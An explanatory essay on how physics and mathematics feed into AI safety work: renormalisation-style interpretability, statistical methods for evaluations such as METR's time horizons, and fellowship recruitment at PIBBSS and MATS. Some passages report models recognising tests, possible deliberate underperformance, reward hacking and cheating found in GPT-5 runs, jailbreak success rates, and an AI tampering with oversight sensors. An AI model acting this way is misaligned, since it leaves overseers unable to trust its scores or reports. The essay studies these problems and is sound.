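| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Renormalisation is a method for tracking how a system's description changes under repeated coarse-graining. In a pattern of ones and zeros, for example, the exact arrangement soon stops mattering, but a small deviation from an even split grows at each step. Physicists call the quantities that grow relevant and those that shrink irrelevant, and they can often predict large-scale behaviour from the few relevant ones.

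Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, of the research organisation Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS), propose applying this to neural networks. They aim to merge fine-grained features into coarser ones and keep only the details that still affect behaviour at the coarser level. The loss *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*² from the previous section is a very simple example, since its second term matters only at a scale too fine for most purposes.

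One weakness of the analogy is that the neurons in a layer have no natural order, whereas a physicist can group atoms with their neighbours. A researcher first has to find a sensible way to group the neurons, which may require much of the understanding that the method is supposed to provide.

Principles of Intelligence calls its wider agenda Physics Inspired Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability, and discussed it at a workshop in April 2026. Vaintrob wants a version of mean-field theory that accounts for rarely active neurons, randomness in training, and hierarchies of features. The plan is to test such theories on networks that share important properties with leading models but are easier to analyse. Ari Brill wants to use the physics of percolation, which describes how random connections form clusters, to generate artificial data with a known hierarchy. Both are research plans, and the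 renormalisation work at the workshop dealt with toy models and learning dynamics.

Two other projects at the workshop seem closer to practical use than renormalisation, and neither requires a full account of a network's internals. Indranil Halder and colleagues used the theory of spin glasses, magnets whose atoms pull in conflicting directions, to derive how an attacker's success rate against a model's safeguards changes with the number of attempts. They checked the result against a range of attacks. Gaia Grosso presented a method from experimental particle physics for finding rare signals without knowing in advance what they look like, and is applying it to unusual internal states in language models.

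### Whether to aim for full understanding

By the time of that workshop, the Google DeepMind team, one of the largest in interpretability, had already turned from the ambition of reverse-engineering networks to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well (Nanda, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Nanda's own work on modular addition is probably the best-known success of the older approach. In Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours' summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", with no clear path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

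Nanda's team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing something new only if those fail. It allows research driven by curiosity, but recommends a realistic setting, a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result.

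In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gives as one example Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could detect when it was being tested. Adding a simple vector to the model's activations changed this awareness more effectively than more complicated methods did. Another argument is that a theory that takes twenty years to develop will be too late to help with very capable systems if they arrive within a few years.

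Supporters of the ambitious approach reply that useful theories rarely look useful at first. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Computational mechanics is a modest example, since physicists developed it to study chaos and researchers later used it to make a correct prediction about transformers. But such examples are weak evidence of how often theories become useful, because most of the ones that led nowhere have been forgotten.

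*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the proxy tasks themselves. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and if researchers keep a method only when it beats less demanding methods that never look inside the model, they will end up with whatever scores well, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The Mess3 regressions show how a score can mislead, because the one that read beliefs most accurately found directions the network barely uses. A pragmatist can fairly answer that reading beliefs was a badly chosen task, and that testing how much the directions affect the network's predictions would have picked the right method.

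Another reason Principles of Intelligence is ambitious is that it wants statistical guarantees strong enough to rely on as systems become more capable. A probe that has caught deception in every test so far doesn't provide such a guarantee, because a new model may represent deception differently. The Transmitter's *Universality of geometric computation in brains, machines* (2026) likewise argues that real AI safety requires scientific laws people understand. The evidence that anyone will find such laws in time is weaker than the case for needing them.

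For people with a physics degree, the disagreement is partly about what to simplify. Physicists usually simplify the system and then analyse it exactly, whereas Nanda recommends simplifying the method and keeping the realistic system. The physicist's approach works well when the discarded details are irrelevant in the renormalisation sense. Renormalisation can often establish this for a magnet, but nobody yet has a comparable argument for a language model. A reasonable guess from a toy model can fail, as it did for the model that converted "fourteen" to February instead of adding modulo 12.

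Researchers can also use toy models to test their methods, which both sides could accept. Emneby and colleagues used Mess3, where they knew the right answer, to find out which kind of regression to trust, and then tried the same methods on Llama-2-7B. Physicists do something similar when they calibrate an instrument on a known source before measuring an unknown one. This use requires the toy model to expose a method's faults, which is a much weaker assumption than that a language model works the same way as the toy model.

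## Measurement and statistics in AI evaluations

Physicists learn to report an uncertainty with each measurement and to calibrate an instrument before they trust it, and both habits help in AI evaluation. But the people who brought statistics into the field borrowed mostly from economics and psychology, and some of the worst problems in evaluation aren't statistical.

### Error bars

Developers often publish a model's test score as a single number and print the highest one in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as an experiment instead. The questions are a random sample from a much larger set that the designers could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

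*√(p(1 − p)/n)*

If a model scores 70% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 64% to 76%, so another model that scores 74% may be no better.

Evaluation questions are often related, which makes the uncertainty in a score larger than if they were independent. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in Thai too. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how much scores within a group of related questions vary together. For Anthropic's models, this raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 points to 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Because the standard error shrinks only with the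 square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

Comparing two models on the same questions can reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores. Suppose model A gets 140 of 200 questions right and model B gets 150, including 134 that both get right. If an analyst treats these as separate experiments, the standard error of the 5-point difference is 4.5 points, and B's lead could easily be chance. But the models differ on only 22 questions, of which B gets 16 right and A gets 6. The standard error calculated from the question-by-question differences is therefore only 2.3 points, and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about 0.4 to 9.6 points. This paired comparison needs no extra testing, but it requires developers to publish results for individual questions.

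Miller also shows how to work out in advance whether a test is large enough. Under fairly typical assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five. Asking each question several times helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the variation between questions.

Switching off the randomness in how a model chooses its words, so that each question always gets the same answer, can make an evaluation less precise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Without randomness, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This triples the variance between questions, which averaging over repeated runs can't reduce.

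An experimental physicist would recognise the basic formula, but the refinements come from the social sciences. Miller credits clustered standard errors to those fields, citing an economics journal, and takes the method for planning sample sizes from a working paper by economists. The paper doesn't give Miller's own training. Physicists can learn these methods, but someone used to counting independent particles may be slower to suspect that 2,500 related questions provide only as much information as 250 independent ones.

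### Measuring difficulty in human time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for the original version of METR's time horizon. One of the shortest was picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes about 3 seconds, and a much longer one was speeding up a financial program by writing custom code for a graphics card, which takes 8 hours.

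Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. For each task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted the success curve described earlier, *p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)*<sup>*k*</sup>*)*, to obtain the 50% horizon *H*.

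The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks a model can manage, and the model may need far less time than a person to complete them. METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate. At 99%, a few broken tasks could determine the result.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They were more confident in this trend than in any single model's horizon. If their one-hour tasks were unusually easy for AI, they would have overestimated every model's horizon, but their estimate of the growth rate would hardly change.

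### A constant rate of failure

A 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses, so the horizon at higher rates matters too. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple way to calculate it. Suppose a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *T* is its half-life:

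*S(t) = 2*<sup>−*t/T*</sup>

If success falls exponentially with task length, a model with a one-hour 50% time horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 60 × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 19 minutes. The length drops to about 9 minutes for 90% success and to less than one minute for 99%.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord was writing, METR had measured time horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate predicts 19 minutes at 80%, and Ord considered the measured value close enough, given the noise. Across models, though, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with the roughly three times predicted by a constant failure rate.

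The choice of curve makes the most difference for long tasks. The table compares Ord's curve with METR's for a model with a one-hour horizon. Setting *k* to 1 makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is about the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
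| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

Repeated runs test Ord's idea better than the shape of an average curve does. If all two-hour tasks had the same risk of failure, a model with a two-hour horizon would pass each one in about half its attempts, and six attempts at one task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third and always failed another third.

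Tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for a model, a possibility Ord had anticipated. Averaging over tasks with different failure rates gives a curve with a longer tail than a single half-life would, and shortens the 80% horizon relative to the 50% one, which fits the measurements. The failure rate could still be constant within each task, but a model's overall half-life is then only a rough average.

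Ord is a philosopher, yet the decay law is something every physics student learns, so this piece of physics content gave physicists little advantage.

### Criticisms and revisions

Time horizons have become important well beyond METR. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The benchmark has therefore attracted a lot of criticism, and some of the most useful criticism is about its figures for how long tasks take humans.

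The time a person needs to complete a task depends heavily on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models performed as the contractors' times predicted. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire who doesn't know the project.

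Survivorship bias affects the times, as it does career statistics. On the two suites that contain the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the average leaves out the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, which supports the original claim that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. The trend could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, but this possible bias remains untested.

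*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised METR's earlier measurements by enlarging the suite to 228 tasks and changing the software that runs them. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two versions of the suite measure slightly different things. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

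Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires enough failures as well as successes, and the best models now fail very few tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take 8 hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

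METR published its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Its first-named contributor is Megan Kinniment, the physics graduate who recommended reading transcripts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a program can check.

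The day after, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with what OpenAI and Google had reported about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated that METR's method would have given the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. The companies' figures for real work were about 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from other benchmarks, which may account for part of the gap. The rest probably reflects a real difference between self-contained tasks with automatic scoring and ordinary work inside a company. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

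### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Educational testers have long had to compare pupils who answered different questions. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties at the same time, from a table of who got what right. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, success depends only on the gap between an ability *α* and a difficulty *θ*:

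*log(p/(1 − p)) = α − θ*

In the Rasch model, the probability of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It rises to 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by 1, and to 88% when the gap is 2. The model belongs to psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, although Georg Rasch had a doctorate in mathematics.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge item response theory as an inspiration, but they replaced its estimated difficulty with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. METR can therefore express a model's ability in minutes. The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item response theory but doesn't tie difficulty to human time. This lets it combine many benchmarks, but its scores have no everyday meaning.

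METR's change assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. As with the scaling laws, a good straight-line fit can hide a mistake. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), both statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and let the relationship between time and difficulty follow a flexible curve that could rise or level off but never fall.

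The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results for tasks they had left out of the fit, the flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

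The models' abilities *α*, rescaled but not converted into time, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast ability has grown, but a less reliable one of how long the tasks are.

Their best model is hierarchical, with attempts grouped by task, tasks by family, and families within the suite. If attempts were independent, as the simpler method assumes, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so an eighth attempt at the same task adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

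Hierarchical models are also useful when there is little data for each group. Suppose a model passes 60% of tasks overall but only 1 of 5 in cryptography. The 20% might reflect a real weakness or bad luck. The simplest hierarchical estimate is a weighted average of the two figures, with a weight on the group's own result of

*τ²/(τ² + s²)*

where *τ* is how much true success rates vary between groups and *s* is the standard error of the group's result. If *τ* is 15 points and *s* is 22, the weight is 0.32 and the estimate for cryptography is 47%. If the model had passed 10 of 50 tasks, *s* would be 7 points and the estimate would be 27%.

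Researchers now use such models for human ratings as well as automatic scores. For *LearnLM* (2024), a Google project on AI tutors, each expert rated each system several times, and the team used hierarchical regressions so that repeated ratings from one person wouldn't count as independent opinions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a statistics package for small evaluations that uses conventional rather than Bayesian methods. Its developers agree that Bayesian methods have advantages for small samples, but they wonder whether people would ignore well-calibrated uncertainties anyway.

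The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has contributed mostly through tools. Its free software Inspect runs evaluations, and Miller notes that it calculates standard errors correctly. METR switched to Inspect in 2026. The institute's researchers have also released HiBayES, a hierarchical Bayesian framework for evaluations with few data points.

Mathematicians who turn to AI safety don't seem especially drawn to this work. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'* was a six-week programme in late 2025 for mathematicians who wanted to enter the field. Only one of its roughly 30 sessions, "Math of Psychometrics & Evaluations", mentions evaluation in its title. Most of the others dealt with learning theory or the theory of agents. One programme is weak evidence, particularly since two of its three organisers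 work on singular learning theory, but it matches the pattern in who developed the methods above.

### Subject experts as examiners

Knowledge of mathematics and physics is more obviously useful for choosing an evaluation's questions and deciding which answers are right. Mathematicians wrote the problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. Fourteen months after introducing the tier, Epoch declared it saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

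*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The graders first marked several of these correct answers wrong, then discovered that the model had found errors in the physicists' own solutions.

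With 50 questions, even this result leaves some uncertainty. The simple formula gives an interval that extends past 100%, because it is inaccurate for small samples and scores near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which corrects for this, runs from about 90% to just under 100%.

Faulty answer keys are common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists re-marked models' answers on six physics benchmarks and found errors in the materials of every one. Such errors accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited, and in many cases the model was right and the official solution was wrong. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a model that never makes a mistake scores 95%. The error bars don't reflect this problem, and finding it requires someone who can do the physics.

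The experts' job is therefore shifting from writing difficult questions to judging disputed answers and work on problems with no fixed answer. The same audit found that AI agents made much less progress on open problems in theoretical physics than similar agents had made in mathematics. Evaluating work on such problems requires people who can judge its quality.

Specialist knowledge is also essential for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a nuclear expert to assess whether its models could help someone develop nuclear weapons. Candidates needed a doctorate in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent experience, and must have worked with a US government laboratory. AI safety experience was an advantage but not a requirement.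 DeepMind also wanted someone who could design tests using unclassified stand-ins for weapons topics.

Judging whether a model's answer would help a nuclear weapons designer requires knowledge of physics that even a brilliant economist would lack, so physicists' advantage in this work can't be explained entirely by selection for general ability. But the knowledge applies to a narrow set of jobs, and a specialist in quantum gravity would need to learn most of the relevant nuclear physics first.

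### Problems that statistics doesn't solve

Asking more questions reduces random error but not systematic errors, and evaluations have several serious ones.

A test may not measure what people take it to measure, which psychometricians call a lack of construct validity. Nguyen and Fithian list questions to ask about any measure like the time horizon, including whether its tasks represent real work and whether human time means the same thing from one task to another. They answer only the questions that data can settle, such as whether the time a task takes humans predicts a model's success. It does for METR's software tasks, but the correlation was low when METR tried tasks about understanding videos, and other researchers also found a low correlation for a broad range of economically useful work. People who do real research have to judge whether a task resembles it.

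Automatic scoring can also overstate how well models perform. For example, a pull request that no maintainer would accept can still pass every test. METR found that models scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automated tests.

Another source of error is elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do. A model may fail a task it could do because the scaffold suits it badly or because it reached its token limit. When METR ran the same tasks on its old and new software, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on the old and 6.0 on the new. o3 also scored significantly higher on the old software, as GPT-4o did, and METR doesn't know exactly why. In a safety test, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because a developer may release a model in the mistaken belief that it lacks a harmful ability.

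METR therefore chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. Afterwards it looks for reward hacking, where a model gets the score without doing the task, and several people review the suspicious runs. This resembles how experimentalists commission a detector, but the work also requires familiarity with how models go wrong, which neither physics nor statistics teaches.

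Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as the Claude model that Anthropic studied did. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, adding more test questions will measure its behaviour in tests more precisely without measuring how it behaves otherwise. A model could also underperform deliberately, and a low score would look the same whether the model lacked the ability or hid it.

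METR had another AI review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not holding back and uncovered many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI questions about whether the results might be misleading. The review depends on the written reasoning being a reasonably accurate record of how the model reached its answers. An experimental physicist would want to calibrate the reviewer first, by training a model to conceal an ability that the researchers know it has and counting how often the reviewer detects the concealment.

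## Recruitment drives and training programmes

Published research contains little about people who moved into AI safety and did not succeed. Fellowships and recruitment drives have lists of everyone they admitted, so their records could be used to measure how often the move succeeds. Few organisers have used their records this way, but some of the records show what newcomers from mathematics and physics find difficult.

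An early attempt to recruit physicists began when Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, talked with Jared Kaplan, then a professor at Johns Hopkins. They discussed encouraging physicists to consider AI research, particularly on reducing risks from advanced AI, and whether to approach them early or late in their careers. Early-career physicists presumably have less to give up, while late-career ones bring more knowledge and may persuade colleagues to follow. They also considered a conference, research grants and an undergraduate summer programme.

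### Wentworth and Segerie on recruiting physicists

The best-known argument for recruiting physicists is Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Wentworth argues that most researchers in the field choose problems because they are easy to make progress on, even if solving them wouldn't prevent a disaster.

One problem Wentworth considers central is finding out what an AI system knows when it can tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the worst case, nobody can tell that anything has gone wrong, so nobody can learn from the mistake. Newcomers tend to see no way to start on this problem and turn to easier ones. A few spend months on the hard problem, get nowhere and leave. People working on easier problems have results to show, and funders keep paying them. Wentworth admits that this process would fill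 the field with easy problems whether or not they were the right ones.

In Wentworth's experience, physicists see where to start. Wentworth thinks the work takes roughly a "physics postdoc" level of intelligence and knowledge, and that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, falls short. The degree itself isn't required, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate one. Wentworth attributes the shortage of such people to recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, because these clubs mostly attract typical science undergraduates. Wentworth has tried training people and doubts that anything can replace years of technical study.

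In the comments on the post, Wentworth added that knowing a lot of applied mathematics mattered more than raw intelligence, because people find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that worked there. This is a claim about content transfer, in which someone who knows enough theories has a good chance of knowing one that fits.

Wentworth's argument covers only these core problems, and Wentworth thinks most empirical safety work avoids them. The argument therefore doesn't show that a team hiring someone to build and run evaluations would do better with a physicist than with a software engineer.

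The evidence is also thin. Wentworth's main example is the people at ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. They had chosen to come, and many were already working on the problems, so the example probably leaves out physicists who had looked at alignment and seen nowhere to start.

Segerie replied that people had already tried something like this and it hadn't worked. About two years earlier, Segerie had organised a symposium for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, one of France's most selective institutions. Its subject was corrigibility, which concerns whether an AI system will let people correct it or switch it off. In the long run, the people who succeeded in the field were those who already cared about the problem, had read a lot about it, reasoned carefully and shared their work online, not the top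 students. ML4Good, a series of training camps that Segerie helps to run, therefore selects applicants on several criteria besides ability.

Segerie's other example was Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for work on quantum computing, who spent two years at OpenAI. In Segerie's view, Aaronson kept to familiar techniques and didn't do much for safety. Aaronson's best-known project there used ideas from cryptography to hide a statistical watermark in a model's text. Segerie predicted that few skilled physicists would want to work on alignment and that those few wouldn't produce good work.

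Neither example is a good test of Wentworth's claim. Olympiad medallists are very able, but they haven't had the years of study that Wentworth thinks essential, and Segerie acknowledged that they might have been too young. Another person involved in recruiting in France pointed out that they hadn't found doctoral students to work on alignment, but hadn't tried to. Aaronson is one person, and not a physicist. Segerie also looked at whether people stayed in the field, and someone can stay for years without making any progress on the problems Wentworth cares about.

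The symposium is better evidence about the selection effect. If exceptional ability at eighteen were enough to explain why some physicists succeed, the medallists should have done well too. Ability may still be necessary, but interest in the problem seems to matter a great deal, though Segerie gave no numbers to show how much.

Some physicists do have that interest. A physics doctoral student who joined the discussion was worried about AI and willing to be "an underpaid gopher" while learning. The student had often taken on projects without the right background and worked out how to do them. The student's only idea for getting started was to apply to MATS.

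### The PIBBSS fellowships

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, came closest to trying what Wentworth recommends, though it drew on many fields besides physics. Its summer fellowships pair researchers who study complex behaviour in nature or society with mentors who work on alignment.

PIBBSS reports that its first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About four fellows came from physics, biophysics, network theory and complex systems. About five came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and three from biology, and the rest came from economics, chemistry and computational social science. The organisers found physicists among the easiest people to attract, which is some evidence against Segerie's prediction that few would be interested.

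Fellows spent six weeks reading about AI risk and then 12 weeks on a research project, for $3,000 a month. The organisers believed that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress and that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little about AI risk beforehand. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as the alternatives.

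PIBBSS didn't report these results by field, and a breakdown would have meant little with only about four physicists. The organisers were also judging their own programme while applying for money to repeat it. Their account of what went wrong is more convincing. Fellows produced too little that other researchers could read, partly because they were aiming for academic papers. Those who tried to apply ideas from their own field to current machine learning needed to know its technical concepts better, and PIBBSS hadn't managed to teach them those concepts.

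In *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan describe a more experienced group in 2023. Most of the 18 fellows were finishing a doctorate or already had a postdoc, and on average they had about three years' more research experience than the 2022 group. This is close to the seniority Wentworth had in mind. The fellows also had to submit three progress reports and present their work publicly at the end, and the organisers were considerably more pleased with the research.

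One of the projects examined whether ordinary training behaves like Bayesian learning, a question that singular learning theory leaves open. Guillaume Corlouer simulated training on models with one or two parameters. The training matched the theory when it moved from a regular region to a singular one, but it sometimes seemed to get stuck in a singular region, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

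Another fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over directly to interpretability, and that some may be useless there. Published papers seldom mention such failures because researchers rarely write up methods that didn't work.

Former fellows have gone on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Epoch AI and academic posts. Nora and Dusan give no totals, so readers can't tell from the list what share of fellows stayed in the field. Insight's public list of data scientists had the same weakness.

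In 2024 the fellowship moved to a shared office for AI safety researchers in London. PIBBSS reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. One fellow, Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, derived some of the smaller terms that the simple version of Watanabe's free energy formula omits. These terms could help answer Vaintrob's objection about finite amounts of data.

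Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, found that sparse autoencoder features don't occur independently of one another, contrary to a common assumption.

Liokumovich's project is a clear case of content transfer, and PIBBSS thinks it might not have happened without the fellowship. Clarke did the more empirical project but didn't come from mathematics or physics. PIBBSS credits Clarke's scientific background and methodological rigour. If that rigour explains the result, physics is only one of several experimental sciences that can provide the relevant training.

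The 2024 report also lists a need for more technical support with experimental work. A similar problem arose in 2022, so even experienced researchers seem to have needed help with the machine learning. Engineers provided that help in the work on singular learning theory.

### A hackathon for physicists

In July 2025, Apart Research ran a weekend hackathon with PIBBSS and Timaeus to involve physicists in technical AI safety. The event ran online and at several local sites, with $2,000 in prizes. People who had already run experiments on neural networks could submit a project, while those with less background could write a proposal or a literature review.

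According to the announcement, physicists are particularly good at switching between theory, experiment and simulation, building toy models, and handling uncertainty. This is a hypothesis about method transfer, with no data to support it. The announcement also includes a warning that words such as "universality" may not mean the same thing in an AI system as in physics, and raises the question of when a toy model stops applying. The warning was sensible, given that later work disputed the universality of Chughtai's "universal" algorithm for group arithmetic.

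The organisers wanted participants to start from a safety problem rather than a favourite technique, which could help them avoid the mistake Segerie thought Aaronson had made. But a weekend is too short to show whether physicists can learn a new field or will stay in it.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS keeps much more detailed records than PIBBSS. In May 2026, it ran 31 analyses of how it had selected fellows for five cohorts, 6.0 to 10.0, which are summarised in MATS (2026). About 2,200 people applied for cohort 10.0, which started in summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. For empirical projects, a language model scored each applicant's materials on research, engineering, mathematics and soft skills. Roughly the top 600 could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

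MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares the weights used in the combined score with those that would have best predicted mentors' choices. The sample was 480 final-stage applicants for empirical projects, 65 of whom were ranked by at least one mentor.

| Score | Weight MATS used | Weight that best predicted mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
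| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

Mathematics seems to have mattered about three times as much as MATS assumed. The zero for machine-learning engineering is probably misleading. Applicants usually reached this stage only if their combined score was high, so those with weak engineering had to be strong in something else. Comparing only these applicants makes engineering look less valuable than it is.

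The fitted weights weren't much better at prediction either. If a mentor ranked one of two applicants and nobody ranked the other, MATS's weights give the ranked applicant the higher score 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the fitted weights. The confidence intervals overlap.

The mentors' preferences depended on the kind of research. Interpretability mentors put the most weight on mathematics and research skills. Those working on oversight and the related field of AI control, which tries to stop untrustworthy AI systems from doing harm, favoured software engineering and soft skills. Mentors who test models' capabilities gave roughly equal weight to most skills but slightly preferred people with weaker soft skills. These preferences fit the evidence that mathematics has contributed more to interpretability than to evaluations, but mentors may simply prefer people who resemble them.

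MATS also reduces an applicant's research score if their experience is far from the projects they want to join. Related experience counts for 85% of its full value and distant experience, which might include string theory, for 60%. Other discounts hardly improved the predictions, but MATS never tried counting distant experience at more than 70%, so it didn't test the effect of counting a physicist's research in full.

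A separate test of research taste, or judgement about what is worth investigating, was almost uncorrelated with the combined score (0.03). It still predicted the mentors' choices about as well as the combined score did, according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. Strong technical scores are therefore weak evidence that an applicant has the judgement mentors want.

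In earlier MATS cohorts, scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings. The same might be true of the mathematics score, but MATS couldn't check because the cohort with those scores had only just started.

For three earlier cohorts, MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict the ratings from several features of the applications, including level of education. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. MATS concludes that applications explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but its figures for the three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%. With only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, chance could account for a good part of the explained variation. Five predictors unrelated to the ratings would on average explain 9% of the variation among the 57 fellows in the earliest of these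 cohorts, for which MATS had about that many predictors.

The ratings are also rather crude. Mentors scored domain skill, research execution, safety knowledge and commitment to the mission separately, but a fellow who did well on one usually did well on all. MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. Such ratings would make it hard to identify a fellow who was brilliant at theory and poor at running experiments, the pattern people often expect from mathematicians.

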